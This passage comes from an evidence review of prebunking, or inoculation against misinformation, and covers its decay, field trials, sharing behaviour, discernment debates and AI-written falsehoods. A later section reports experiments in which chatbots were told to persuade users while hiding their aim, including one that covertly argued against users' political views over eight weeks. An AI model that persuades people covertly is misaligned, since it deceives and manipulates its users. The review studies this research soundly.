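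People who see a prebunking advertisement on YouTube go straight on to the video they came for, without being asked to practise what they learned. Capewell and colleagues found no sign that showing unrelated videos alongside the lesson weakened it, so the lack of practice, rather than the surrounding videos, seems to weaken the advertisements. They consider active rehearsal necessary for a lasting effect and acknowledge that this limits how far such lessons can scale.

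Van der Linden and colleagues, in their statement for the American Psychological Association, report that effects last at least a week, and three months or more when people receive brief reminders. In experiments with the Bad News game, the reminders seem to have been the researchers' own tests. According to the review *Interventions for combating COVID-19 misinformation*, the effect in those experiments lasted when participants took regular tests and disappeared within two months when they didn't.

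Maertens, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2022), in *Reports on Task WP2.2 (inoculation and diffusion)*, used a better design for measuring decay. Their participants played a 15-minute game about vaccine misinformation, and each took a single test on a randomly chosen day between 0 and 30. The average effect was d = 0.76 over the first ten days and about 0.3 in each of the two following periods, when it was no longer significant. Playing the game again on about day 10 kept the effect significant to the end of the month. The 0.76 estimate is based on fewer than 50 people and could be anywhere from 0.04 to 1.47. Because it is an average over ten days, it also can't show whether most of the loss came on day 2 or day 9. The game ended with an exercise in judging headlines, with instant feedback, and the researchers then asked players to write a message warning others about misleading information.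 An advertisement offers neither kind of practice, so its effect probably fades faster.

### Five months on Instagram

The effect of the British Instagram campaign, by contrast, did not fade over five months. In February 2025, viewers outscored the control group by 21 points. When van der Linden and colleagues ran a second poll in July, 66.4 percent of viewers and 44.0 percent of the control group gave the right answer, a lift of about 22 points. They suggest that a lesson on a single technique is easy to remember. But the video that lost its effect within two weeks in the American experiments also taught a single technique, and it was slightly longer and shown to people whom the researchers paid to watch it.

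The Instagram figures may reflect who watched the video rather than what they learned from it. In July, as in February, the poll compared people who had chosen to watch half the video with a control group that had not been selected this way. If those viewers were already more likely to answer correctly, they could have kept the same lead even after forgetting the whole lesson. That would explain why the lift did not shrink in five months. In July, viewers were also still nearly three times as likely as the control group to click the link about prebunking, much as they had been in February, which suggests that they respond to advertisements more readily in general.

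Uneven dropout could also hide a loss. Answers from viewers fell from 403 to 244, while the control group supplied 432, because the team could show the poll to more control users but had only a fixed list of viewers. If only 30 in every 100 viewers still remembered the lesson by July, but those 30 were three times as likely as the rest to answer the poll, they would supply 90 of every 160 answers, and more than half of viewers would appear to remember it. Van der Linden and colleagues concede that the users who answered the second time may have been more motivated.

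Some people may also have answered both polls, in which case the first would have served as practice. The team think this unlikely because they drew on such a large pool. If people answered at random, only two or three viewers would appear in both polls. But someone who answers an Instagram poll that more than 99 percent of users ignore is much more likely than average to answer the next one. Instagram doesn't reveal who answered, so nobody can check how many people took both.

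Repetition may have helped too. Instagram showed the advertisement 889,336 times, an average of more than twice per person reached, though the American experiment gives little reason to expect that repeating the same video helps much. The poll was also easier than the laboratory task, because people could pick "fearmongering" from two options with only a vague memory of the word, whereas rating ten unlabelled posts required them to apply the idea.

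Even taken at face value, the two polls don't show that the effect held steady. Each lift has a margin of error of about seven points. The change between them could be anything from a fall of about nine points to a rise of about eleven, so the effect could have shrunk by two-fifths.

The laboratory evidence deserves more weight because researchers assigned people to groups at random. It is reasonable to assume that someone who watches a technique video once and never practises loses most of the effect within a week or two. Two days is a plausible pessimistic figure, based on Capewell and colleagues' result. A month is optimistic and probably requires practice or a good reminder. The Instagram result is a reason to keep looking for longer effects, but it is too weak to justify planning on them.

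### What a sound field test would need

In a better test, the platform would set aside a random control group before the campaign and keep the video from it until the last survey. Google's Brand Lift tool already creates control groups, but the published surveys stop within days. The platform would survey each person only once, on a randomly chosen date, say 1, 7, 30 or 90 days after the campaign reached them, so that an earlier survey couldn't act as a booster.

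The survey should go to people who skipped the video as well as those who watched it, which removes the advantage that self-selected viewers had on Instagram. It should include harmless headlines, to distinguish a lasting ability to spot manipulation from lasting general suspicion. Researchers would also need to report the response rate for each group and date, and pay a sample of non-responders to answer, to find out whether they remember less. Researchers could also randomly assign people to receive no booster, the same video again, a short reminder of the technique, or a single practice question, and compare the results.

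Measuring how much the effect fades is difficult because it takes very large surveys. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that a lift has fallen from 5 points to 2.5, researchers would need about 12,500 answers from viewers and 12,500 from controls on each of two dates, or 50,000 in all. The survey for the EU campaign collected six times that number, but detecting a halving of that campaign's own lift of 1.53 points would take more than half a million answers. The false-dichotomy video from the American campaign, which had a larger effect than its companion, would be a more practical place to start.

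## Whether people use the lesson in a real feed

Viewers surveyed after Jigsaw's campaigns were asked to name a technique. The surveys therefore could not show whether people notice, without prompting, that the lesson applies to a post, which is the transfer problem Pennycook's group raises. There is less research on that question, and its results are less encouraging than those of the surveys.

### One video, four feeds

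*Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* reports four randomised experiments in which Wang and her co-authors used the same inoculation video but varied the posts around it. The 3,832 participants scrolled through a mock platform called Yourfeed and were told to browse as usual, liking or sharing whatever they wanted. Partway through, a pop-up window played either the 2022 animation on emotional language or a video about bananas, freezer burn or curling. The researchers then tested whether the animation changed reactions to emotional posts more than reactions to neutral ones.

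| Posts in the feed | Participants | Length of the feed | Effect on sharing emotional posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real tweets | 953 | 120 posts, 40 of them before the video | None |
| Real tweets | 962 | 80 posts, 20 before the video | None |
| Invented posts using five manipulation techniques, plus neutral ones | 951 | 80 posts, 20 before the video | None |
| Invented posts, either emotional or neutral | 966 | 54 posts, 27 before the video | Fell (d = 0.16) |

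The real tweets all came from a single day in September 2022. In a separate experiment without any video, 974 people shared the negative tweets more often and liked the positive ones more often, much as users of real platforms do. The video did not change this tendency.

In the simplest feed, the video cut the odds of sharing an emotional post by about a fifth, relative to neutral posts. Participants there shared roughly 12 percent of what they saw, so a person who would otherwise have shared 12 emotional posts in 100 would share about 10. That is close to the d of 0.21 that Roozenbeek's team had reported for sharing when people saw posts one at a time, so scrolling alone doesn't seem to have weakened the lesson much. In the feed that mixed five techniques, the data fit no effect about 50 times better than they fit an effect (a Bayes factor of about 50 to 1). The study could still have missed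 a very small effect, but a small sample is unlikely to explain this result.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the other techniques in the mixed feed distracted people from the one they had learned about. The experiments can't quite prove that, because the two feeds differed in other ways. The simple feed was shorter and contained no manipulative posts before the video, so the emotional posts after it would have stood out. The team also did not randomly assign people to the feeds. In the mixed feed, likes for emotional posts fell slightly (d = 0.12), but the drop was not quite statistically significant, and it weakened when the team counted only attentive participants.

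The researchers call their results on time spent per post inconclusive. In the simple feed, people who stayed on the page throughout the video spent less time on emotional posts after the lesson. When the researchers instead excluded people who had failed an attention check, the remaining participants spent more time on emotional posts. The researchers had expected that a working lesson might change viewing time in either direction, since viewers could skip an emotional post or stop to examine it.

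They also offer an explanation that fits what Capewell and colleagues found about practice. A feed of only clear examples and neutral posts resembles the rating exercise that usually follows an inoculation video, and it may have helped people consolidate the lesson. An advertiser can't arrange such a feed, because the platform decides which posts come next.

### What people say they would share, and what they write

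Many people share hostile political content because it attacks the other side, and a lesson about spotting techniques doesn't address that motive. In *Inoculation reduces social media engagement with affectively polarized content*, Smith, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested a video that does. Affective polarization is dislike of political opponents as people, beyond disagreement with their policies. The video warned viewers that "hate pushers" use scapegoating, insults and emotional language to divide a society, and illustrated this with people in red ties and people in blue ties.

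In two British experiments, 760 and 864 people who identified as Leavers or Remainers, and who said they shared political posts, watched either this video or one about the British political system. Each then saw two invented headlines that favoured their own side of the Brexit argument, only one of which derided the opposing side. People who had watched the inoculation video said they were less likely to click on or share the headlines, but watching it accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation in their answers. It also lowered interest in both headlines about equally. Smith and colleagues regard that as a problem, because arguing a position without insulting anyone is a normal part of democratic debate.

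The American experiment went better. A sample of 1,652 Democrats and Republicans read a short text in place of the video and then rated six news items about abortion, mostly built from real headlines. The text explained about 3 percent of the variation and reduced interest in the derogatory items very slightly more than in the others. The researchers suspect that Americans felt more strongly about abortion, with the debate still fresh after the Supreme Court's 2022 ruling, than the British did about Brexit. They changed the country, topic, headlines and format at once, so any of these could explain the better result.

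These self-reports conflict with the results from Yourfeed, where people faced with real tweets or several techniques behaved as if they had never seen the lesson. Smith's participants didn't use a feed. They read one headline at a time and then answered a question about sharing it, which gives people a reason to stop and think. That question may explain part of the difference. The lessons may also have contributed, since Smith's video gave people a reason not to share, while the emotional-language video mostly taught them to recognise such language.

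People may describe themselves as better behaved than they are. The British participants said they preferred the headlines without insults, while research on real platforms tends to find that attacks on opponents attract more engagement. The Americans did prefer the derogatory items, so this doesn't hold everywhere. Smith and colleagues point out that in earlier research, what people said they would share correlated with what they did share at r = 0.44. At that correlation, people's answers account for about a fifth of the variation in real sharing.

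The team then tested whether the lesson changed what people write. In three more American experiments, with 599, 645 and 634 participants, people watched the video or a control and then wrote about abortion. In one experiment, they wrote a reply to a hostile post from the opposing side. Software scored how closely each text resembled a dictionary of polarized language, and the inoculated group scored the same as the control group every time. The measure may be too blunt to detect a change, because it averages every word, and most words in a text of about 80 words on abortion will be about the topic itself. Smith and colleagues favour another explanation, that the video presented hate as something other people push, so viewers may not have thought the lesson applied to them.

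### Two campaigns on Twitter

In their October 2025 statement for the American Psychological Association, van der Linden and colleagues noted that no field study of prebunking had measured behaviour such as sharing. A month later, Roozenbeek and colleagues published two field studies that did. They began with 4,963 accounts that had each posted at least one tweet classed as misinformation by Birdwatch, Twitter's volunteer fact-checking programme. They collected recent followers of most of these accounts and removed likely bots and very small accounts, which left 967,640 users. They assigned one group to see a 30-second version of the emotional-language video and the other to see a video about how children learn. The advertising cost $15,563.

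Contrary to the researchers' expectations, viewers did not post or retweet less angry and fearful content, or link less often to unreliable news sites. In the first campaign, about 0.47 percent of tweets with links in each group pointed to unreliable sites (39,055 of 8.22 million in the treatment group and 39,361 of 8.37 million in the control group).

Twitter's loose matching of advertising lists makes this result nearly uninformative. The platform filled most of the audience with people who were not on the researchers' list, so at most 7.5 percent of the users on the list saw a video. Even that figure looks too high, because it counts a person who saw the advertisement twice as two people. It falls to about 4 percent if we count only the showings that Twitter recorded as video views. Some people in the control group may also have seen the inoculation video.

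If the video had worked very well, everyone who saw it might have cut their links to unreliable sites by a tenth. Because only 7.5 percent of the group saw it, the group's overall rate would still have fallen by just 0.0035 of a percentage point or so. The two groups in the first campaign differed by 0.0044 points, in the wrong direction. Ordinary differences between the groups would have hidden a real and useful effect, so Roozenbeek and colleagues decline to call their finding a true null. But it is not evidence that the video changes sharing either.

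A follow-up survey tested whether users could tell manipulative posts from neutral ones, but it got only 68 valid answers, compared with about a thousand in the laboratory version. The team also registered a third study but never ran it, because the money left in their advertising account disappeared overnight in February 2023.

### How a choice of hours can produce a result

The most useful part of the paper may be its analysis of how easily the team could have reported a success. They measured how much the treatment group's retweets changed after the launch, subtracted the control group's change, and repeated the calculation over different time periods.

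Over the whole period, the groups differed significantly on most of the emotions the software tracked. The team doesn't believe the video caused this, because Capewell and colleagues had found that the effect of the same lesson disappeared within 48 hours. In the 24 or 12 hours on either side of the launch, the groups still differed significantly, but not in anger, fear or disgust, the emotions the video warns about. Both positive and negative emotions rose in some cases and fell in others. Narrowing the window to six and then three hours changed which effects were significant and reversed the direction of some of them. With one hour on either side, almost no significant differences remained.

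A second method, which used the control group to predict what the treatment group would have posted without the video, did no better. It found no effect on anger, fear or sadness when posts were averaged over six-hour blocks. With hourly averages over three days, it showed the treatment group retweeting slightly more anger and sadness, the opposite of the first method's result. The researchers also compared the groups hour by hour in 576 separate tests, of which five or six would be significant by luck alone at their 1 percent threshold.

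Roozenbeek and colleagues add that earlier field studies of other interventions used a variety of time windows, some of which the researchers had not fixed in advance. A reported effect on sharing that lasts a few hours is therefore weak evidence unless the researchers chose that window before looking at the data.

### Six conditions for a change in sharing

Even a perfectly run campaign might change very little sharing, because each of the six steps that Roozenbeek and colleagues count leaves a smaller group than the one before. In full, the conditions are:

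1. Some users share false or manipulative content. They do, but they are a small group.
2. Some of them share it by mistake, without a strong motive. The team cites research suggesting that most people who share political falsehoods do so out of partisanship, and other research suggesting that much of this sharing is habit.
3. Some of those people are open to a lesson, in the sense that an advertisement could get them to watch a video or play a game.
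4. They do watch it, to the end, and learn what it teaches.
5. They come across such content before the lesson fades. A one-line reminder to think about accuracy may last seconds or an hour, and a game may last days or weeks.
6. They would have shared that content if they had not seen the lesson.

People in the Yourfeed experiments had to sit through the video and then went straight back to the feed, which met the fifth condition completely and the fourth as far as a researcher can. The lesson still failed in three of the four feeds. This suggests a further condition: people must notice, among everything else on the screen, that a post is an example of what they learned. Smith's experiments give some reason to relax the second condition, because a lesson aimed at partisan motives lowered committed partisans' stated willingness to share.

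All six conditions concern sharing, which most people seldom do. A viewer who never shares anything could still believe fewer falsehoods or scroll past them sooner, and retweet counts would not reflect this. Roozenbeek and colleagues suggest measuring how long people watch misleading videos on YouTube, which would require data that only Google has.

Roozenbeek and colleagues found one study in which a single lesson changed real behaviour for as long as a week. Lees and colleagues gave people a quiz on recognising troll accounts, and afterward those people retweeted less of everything, including reliable content. Roozenbeek and colleagues think the quiz may have left them less sure of what to believe online.

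### Sharper judgement or more suspicion

Signal detection theory, a method that grew out of research on radar operators in the Second World War, separates sharper judgement from general suspicion. It distinguishes discrimination, the ability to tell one kind of item from another, from response bias, the general readiness to call items false. One common measure of discrimination is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

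where H is the share of false headlines that a person calls false, F is the share of true headlines that the person calls false, and z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. (This d′ is different from Cohen's d.) Suppose that before a lesson someone rejects 30 percent of false headlines and 5 percent of true ones, and afterward rejects 60 percent and 20 percent. The gap between the two has grown from 25 points to 40, which looks like better judgement. But d′ was 1.12 before and is 1.09 now. The person has only lowered the bar for suspicion.

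This matters because most news is true. If 5 percent of headlines are false, 1,000 headlines contain 50 false ones and 950 true ones, so the person in the example now rejects 15 more false headlines and about 140 more true ones. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) make the same argument in general terms in *Re-examining the bad news game*, and add that someone made wary of all health claims might doubt that vaccines protect against serious illness as readily as they doubt that 5G masts cause COVID-19.

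Modirrousta-Galian and Higham had applied this kind of analysis in 2023 to the existing data on the games Bad News and Go Viral!. In all but two of the data sets on Bad News, players became readier to call headlines false but no better at telling false from true. Seabrooke and colleagues attribute one exception, Roozenbeek and van der Linden's original 2019 study, to its true headlines, which were so well known that players rated them near the top of the scale before playing. The other exception, an Indian study of 1,002 people, showed a respectable gain (d = 0.45), but all participants judged one set of headlines before the game and another after it, so the second set may have been easier.

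To check, the three researchers gave the same headlines to 150 Indian participants and swapped the order of the two sets for half of them. Discrimination, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after, and suspicion did not rise significantly either. The researchers admit that the test was weak. Each set contained six false headlines and only two true ones, there was no control group, and 150 people are too few to detect an effect much smaller than d = 0.30. The test casts doubt on the Indian result but does not show that the game has no effect.

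Defenders of inoculation answered with much more data. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), including van der Linden and Lewandowsky, used the critics' own framework to reanalyse 33 experiments with 37,025 participants in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*. Both games and videos made participants better at telling reliable news from unreliable news, and neither made them more sceptical or more credulous overall.

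Tom Stafford, who writes a newsletter on psychology and reasoning, calls the analysis rigorous and says it moved him back toward thinking that inoculation works. But in *Helping people spot misinformation* he also notes that all 33 experiments come from one extended research group. If they share a flaw, such as false headlines that are easier to spot than real ones, pooling them does not remove it. His reservation seems fair, and the Yourfeed results strengthen it, because there the lesson worked only on posts its developers had written, and only when nothing else interfered.

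Stafford contrasts the meta-analysis with an independent study by Hoes and colleagues (2024), who collected their own data and found that people became more sceptical but no better at judging what was true. That study is weaker evidence about videos because it tested well-known remedies such as fact-checks and media literacy tips, and a tip to be careful differs from a lesson on a technique.

*Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, an earlier meta-analysis of 42 studies and 42,530 participants, also found that inoculation improves discernment, but only 12 of its studies reported that outcome. Thirty-one reported how credible people found misinformation, and only eight reported whether people became more selective about what they would share. Seabrooke and colleagues add that in the studies covered by both this analysis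 and their colleagues' 2023 one, the effect on ratings of real news was mostly negative. On those studies, the two sides disagree less than their conclusions imply.

### Newer trials

Randomised trials of newer lessons have given mixed results. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience to and reduces willingness to share vaccine misinformation* reports three trials of a game called Bad Vaxx, with 2,326 participants. Players became better at distinguishing vaccine misinformation from other content. They improved more when they played a character fighting misinformation than when they played one spreading it, which raises a question about the design of Bad News, where the player spreads it. *Effectiveness of an online vaccine misinformation game for Arabic-speaking Australians* reports a trial in which a game called Cranky Uncle did no better than a video about climate change at improving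 discernment, attitudes to vaccines or trust in institutions. An earlier evaluation of a version of Cranky Uncle in Uganda and Kenya found modest gains, but it compared players before and after the game and had no control group.

Seabrooke and colleagues suggest two reasons why a lesson on techniques might not improve judgement. Bad News concentrates on spotting false news and gives players hardly any help in recognising true news, but discernment requires both. The techniques may also be unreliable signs of falsehood, since reputable newspapers published highly polarized coverage of COVID-19.

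In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, a lesson on accuracy made participants slightly better at recognising false statements that argue for delaying climate action (0.11 of a standard deviation). It made no meaningful difference to how they judged true statements, so it didn't make them suspicious of everything. But the benefit was narrow, because the lesson also made no meaningful difference to how they judged false statements that support climate action.

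### Is some suspicion healthy?

Van der Linden and colleagues accept in their statement that some prebunks may make people slightly less willing to trust ambiguous real news, and that any intervention might add some general scepticism. One of their two defences is that the scepticism may come from the test, because people grow more suspicious when a test contains more false items than true ones. The Indian headlines, six false and two true, are a clear example of such a test. But Seabrooke and colleagues took them from an earlier study that had reported a benefit, and many other Bad News experiments used similarly small sets. If lopsided tests exaggerate scepticism, they also make the apparent successes harder to interpret.

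The other defence is that some added doubt may be healthy. Reputable outlets sometimes sensationalise too, and van der Linden and colleagues see no harm if readers become a little less certain of a mostly true headline presented in a misleading way. This is reasonable for lurid headlines, but the harmless statements in the 12-country test of the EU videos were dull and accurate. After the long scapegoating video, viewers mislabelled about 8 more of every 100 harmless statements and correctly labelled 14 more of every 100 manipulative ones. In a feed where one post in ten is manipulative, that would mean 14 more correct labels and about 72 more false alarms in every 1,000 posts. However, labelling a post doesn't mean disbelieving it, and viewers did not rate the harmless statements as more manipulative.

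Both camps take feedback seriously as a remedy. Van der Linden and colleagues cite experiments in which telling players which of their answers were right counteracted excess suspicion. Seabrooke and colleagues agree that feedback is promising, but they describe the gain from adding it to Bad News as negligible (d = 0.06 in the largest experiment). An unskippable advertisement can't mark answers, so a video campaign would need a quiz after the video to give feedback.

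Researchers also disagree about whether these lessons count as inoculation. Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Studies Testing Digital Interventions to Inoculate Against Misinformation*, reviewed the theory and methods behind the games and videos. Media Education Lab's *Assessing the Evidence for Digital Interventions to Inoculate against Misinformation* (2025), the announcement of a talk by Loughnan on the review, describes them as promising but notes that some research leaves their status as effective inoculation "unclear". The distinction affects how researchers should measure success. McGuire's participants already held a belief, and the treatment helped them defend it, so resistance was a sensible measure. A viewer of a scapegoating video has no particular belief to defend and is learning to tell posts that use scapegoating from posts that don't, so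 researchers need to count both the scapegoating posts viewers miss and the other posts they wrongly flag.

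## Whether prebunks can match what AI writes

Prebunks that teach people to recognise a manipulation technique, such as scapegoating, better prepare them only for stories that use it. These prebunks can keep pace with AI if AI-written falsehoods continue to use the techniques in the videos. Prebunks about specific stories don't depend on that, but somebody has to know the story before most people hear it.

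### Techniques in human and AI falsehoods

In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), Guo, Ye and colleagues used a language model to label the persuasion tactics in 214,646 claims that fact-checkers in 51 languages had examined between 2019 and April 2024. Two of the researchers sorted the labels into 48 strategies and then into 13 groups. Appeals to authority and to emotion each appeared in about 65 percent of the claims, distortion of real information in 34 percent and appeals to fear in 30 percent. Conspiracy theories tended to appear alongside appeals to fear and fabricated information, a pattern that held in all 15 languages with at least 3,000 claims.

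These results support the idea that falsehoods rely on a limited number of techniques. They give weaker support for treating those techniques as warning signs, because the two most common ones also appear in accurate news. A health ministry's vaccine advice appeals to authority, and a true report on a famine appeals to emotion. Fact-checkers had rated more than three-quarters of the claims false or misleading, so the count can't show how much more often false claims use a technique than true ones do. Most of the claims also date from before AI text became common.

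Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026), in *When Agents Persuade*, compared propaganda written by AI and by humans. They took the central claim of each of 1,000 news articles, about half of them propaganda, and asked three language models to write a propaganda article on it. Software trained on human propaganda then counted the techniques used. All three models used loaded language, exaggeration and flag-waving (appeals to national or group pride) more often than human propagandists did. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, used flag-waving three times as often and appeals to fear four times as often. It used name-calling about as often as humans did, while the other two models used it a third to half as often.

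On this evidence, AI propaganda should be easier to spot than human propaganda, at least for someone who has watched a video on emotional language, but the researchers had asked for text in the style of propaganda. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for non-propaganda articles, it used 1.2 techniques per article on average, and the software classed none of the articles as propaganda. The amount of manipulative wording in AI text depends on the request, so a producer who knows about prebunking campaigns can ask for less of it.

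That would put the producer at a disadvantage if the techniques make a falsehood more convincing. Guo and colleagues tested this with 2,000 false claims that a model wrote about 20 recent events, some of them following instructions based on the most common strategies. To avoid showing people that much deliberately persuasive falsehood, the researchers had other models simulate readers, using profiles built from real Americans' survey answers, and rate how believable each claim was on a seven-point scale. Claims written without the instructions averaged 2.68, and the best of those written with them averaged 2.94. Claims that had really circulated about the same events averaged 3.13. If simulated readers are any guide to human ones, the techniques helped a little.

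Experiments show that even older AI models could write convincing text. Jose and colleagues cite a study by Goldstein and colleagues (2024) in which 43.5 percent of people who read propaganda by GPT-3, a model from 2020, agreed with its main claim, compared with 24.4 percent of a control group. Baydili and colleagues describe an experiment in which 697 participants rated false tweets by GPT-3 as true more often than false tweets by people. Current models probably write better than GPT-3 did.

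### Chatbots that argue from facts

In conversation, a calm style seems to change the most minds. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots on political issues in Britain and found that long conversations packed with information worked best. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports that the most effective instruction in that research was to persuade with facts and evidence without revealing the chatbot's goal. Hackenburg's team also found that the methods that made chatbots more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate. Someone who has watched videos on scapegoating and false dichotomies would find neither in such a conversation. A chatbot that politely gives one false figure on hospital waiting times among four true ones uses no technique taught in any of Jigsaw's videos.

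Showing people a chatbot's instructions does seem to make it less persuasive. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave that same instruction to a newer chatbot, which then argued for one of 60 policies with each of 1,500 British adults. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among participants who got no notice, and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent "AI-generated" label modelled on the European Union's. The label probably added nothing new, since 98 to 99 percent of people in every group knew they were talking to a chatbot. Support rose by only 6.3 points in a third group, which saw the label together with the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its aim.

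People may not need that much detail. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave some of 3,208 Americans a short notice before they talked with a persuasive chatbot. It explained that people can instruct language models to persuade, and that the models may present one side of an issue. The notice cut the change in people's attitudes by 48 percent (95 percent interval 37 to 60), or about two points on a 100-point scale. Telling people which side the chatbot would take made no significant difference. People's general trust in AI hardly fell.

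In inoculation theory, these notices are forewarnings without a refutation or a weakened example. People saw them just before the conversation, so the notices avoided the decay seen with advertisements. Neither team tested whether a notice seen a week earlier would still work. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that the effect may weaken as people get used to such notices. The warnings also concerned political opinions, where both sides usually have reasonable arguments, so they may have made people resist good arguments as well as bad ones.

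A warning did less in a study of shopping. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports that participants were told in advance that a chatbot would promote some products, and that those products were labeled "Sponsored" throughout. The researchers concluded that such notices were not enough to make people see the persuasion. One possible reason is that shoppers have learned to ignore "Sponsored" labels.

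A chatbot can also persuade people only if the subject comes up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, recruited 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot for everyday tasks. For one group, the chatbot secretly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. After eight weeks, that group's attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. In another group, a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued the point moved attitudes by 0.36. Only 60 percent of the first group ever discussed the subject with the chatbot, even after the researchers added economics stories and suggested topics. If the whole effect came from that 60 percent, their attitudes still moved by only about 0.06 standard deviations on average, a sixth of the effect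 of the open argument.

The result gives less reason to fear that chatbots will quietly shift a population's views, but it is weaker evidence about people who ask a chatbot about the topic on which it is slanted. Earlier in the same project, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that took a favourable view of it. Attitudes moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. A voter who asks about a candidate is more like these participants than the ones who heard about basic income while planning a holiday.

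### A briefing tested on AI-made claims

Guo and colleagues also tested a technique lesson against falsehoods written by AI, randomly assigning 749 American adults to one of five groups. One group read a briefing on the 13 categories of strategies, how common each was and which went together, and practised on three claims with feedback. The briefing included a reminder that persuasive wording doesn't make a claim false. Participants then rated how believable 20 claims were. GPT-4o wrote all the false claims, which concerned events after October 2023.

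The briefing widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points on a seven-point scale (d = 0.15), which was not statistically significant. The experiment was too small to show whether the briefing helped, because detecting an effect of that size four times out of five takes about 700 people per group, and these groups had 145 and 155. The gain was 0.42 points on claims about topics that participants called unfamiliar (95 percent interval 0.03 to 0.80) and 0.04 on familiar ones. This is encouraging because fact-checks come too late for unfamiliar claims. But participants reported their familiarity after the briefing, which could have influenced their answers.

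The briefing did not make people more suspicious in general. Average belief in the true claims was almost identical in all five groups. In this respect it did better than the EU videos, perhaps because of the reminder. When the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, the list of strategies without the reminder, it became more doubtful of true claims but no more doubtful of false ones. The human participants did not become more doubtful of true claims, so the reminder may matter less for people.

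When participants explained their ratings of false claims in writing, though, they named a strategy from the briefing in only 4.1 percent of explanations, compared with 1.3 percent without the briefing. An advertisement would presumably do worse, because it has no time to cover 13 groups of strategies or let viewers practice. Even among paid volunteers, 15 percent dropped out of the groups that got the strategies, compared with 8 percent in the other groups.

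### Protection against techniques the video didn't teach

If AI lets producers switch techniques easily, a lesson is worth more when it also protects against techniques it doesn't mention, which researchers call cross-protection. Older evidence often cited for this shows only that a lesson can carry over from one subject to another. Lewandowsky and Yesilada (2021), in *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation*, identified three techniques in extremist YouTube videos: hasty generalisation, emotional appeals and polarisation. They explained these in a five-minute animation that never mentioned Islam. Among 591 British participants, those who watched the animation found both an Islamophobic and an Islamist video less reliable, and agreed with them less, than those who watched a video about bitcoin. But Lewandowsky and Yesilada had written both extremist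 scripts around the same three techniques, so the study didn't test protection against new ones.

The 12-country experiment with the EU election videos is a better test. Participants first judged statements that used the technique in their video, then statements that used the two other techniques. The table gives the change in discernment (Cohen's d) on the rating scale for the 50-second videos, as reported by Biddlestone and colleagues. Values marked "n.s." were not statistically significant.

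| Video | Scapegoating statements | Decontextualised statements | Discrediting statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scapegoating | 0.08 (taught) | 0.04 n.s. | 0.04 n.s. |
| Decontextualisation | 0.10 | 0.10 (taught) | 0.09 |
| Discrediting | 0.08 | 0.02 n.s. | 0.12 (taught) |

The decontextualisation video helped about as much with techniques it didn't cover, such as scapegoating, as with its own. This suggests that its viewers had become a little more alert to manipulation in general. The scapegoating video gave no clear protection against other techniques, and the 20-second versions did in only one of six cases. So there is some cross-protection, but it is patchy, and the effect is small to begin with (d ≈ 0.1).

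When participants had to name the technique, each of the six videos made them better at labelling manipulative statements that used techniques it hadn't taught. This may not be cross-protection, because people who have just seen a warning about manipulation may pick "none of the above" less often. As with the taught techniques, participants also mislabelled more harmless statements, in 11 of the 12 combinations of video and untaught technique. Only the two discrediting videos improved overall discernment, and only for scapegoating.

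### Fabricated pictures, voices and doctors

Technique videos mostly cover methods of argument, but AI can also fabricate the evidence and sources behind a message. Baydili and colleagues distinguish between whether a health claim is accurate, whether the evidence for it is authentic, and who is making it, each of which needs its own check. They cite research in which language models wrote false health texts for different demographic groups, with scientific-looking references and invented testimonials from patients and doctors. In another test, image tools produced 20 realistic pictures in under two minutes.

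The video on decontextualisation came closest to preparing people for this. According to TIME, it told viewers to watch for surprising content, unreliable-looking sources, and video or audio that seemed manipulated or reused. The advice about manipulated footage gets less useful as the visible flaws in synthetic media disappear, and people who look for flaws and find none may trust a fake more. The 12-country experiment couldn't test this because its statements were all text. One of them, quoted by Biddlestone and colleagues, described a peaceful photo under a headline about a violent protest.

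A lesson on fake experts seems better suited to the AI-generated doctors who recommend cures on TikTok. In *Tune in to the prebunking network!*, Biddlestone, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) tested a short video on fake experts and five others in two experiments with about 1,600 people each. All six made viewers more likely to detect the relevant kind of manipulation, but the fake-expert video did not make them better at telling manipulative content from other content. Only the videos on polarisation and on the strawman fallacy (attacking a distorted version of an opponent's argument) did. A viewer who checks credentials can still be fooled by a synthetic copy of a real doctor, because the name and qualifications are genuine.

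### Answering the rumour itself

Story prebunks avoid many of these problems, because a viewer who knows how election offices check postal ballots can reject a false story about them whether it is lurid or calm, and whether a person or a machine wrote it. The best recent test is *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility* (Carey, Fogarty and colleagues, 2025), which describes three experiments on claims of election fraud, two in the United States and one in Brazil. In both countries, supporters of the losing candidate, Donald Trump or Jair Bolsonaro, had stormed government buildings after the election.

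In the first experiment, 3,772 Americans read five short articles before the 2022 midterm elections. The prebunk group first read a warning about groups that mislead voters. They then read about safeguards such as the certification of voting machines, each paired with the rumour it answered. A second group read about Republican judges and officials who had rejected Trump's claims, and a third read about subjects like hiking and sauces. The Brazilian experiment, with 2,949 people in February 2023, used the same design with material from the country's electoral court. In January 2023 the team went back to Americans from the first experiment and randomly left out the warning for some of those who read the prebunk.

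The table shows some of the results, with the difference converted to Cohen's h. In rows about false statements, a lower figure is better.

| Experiment | Measure | Placebo | Prebunk | h |
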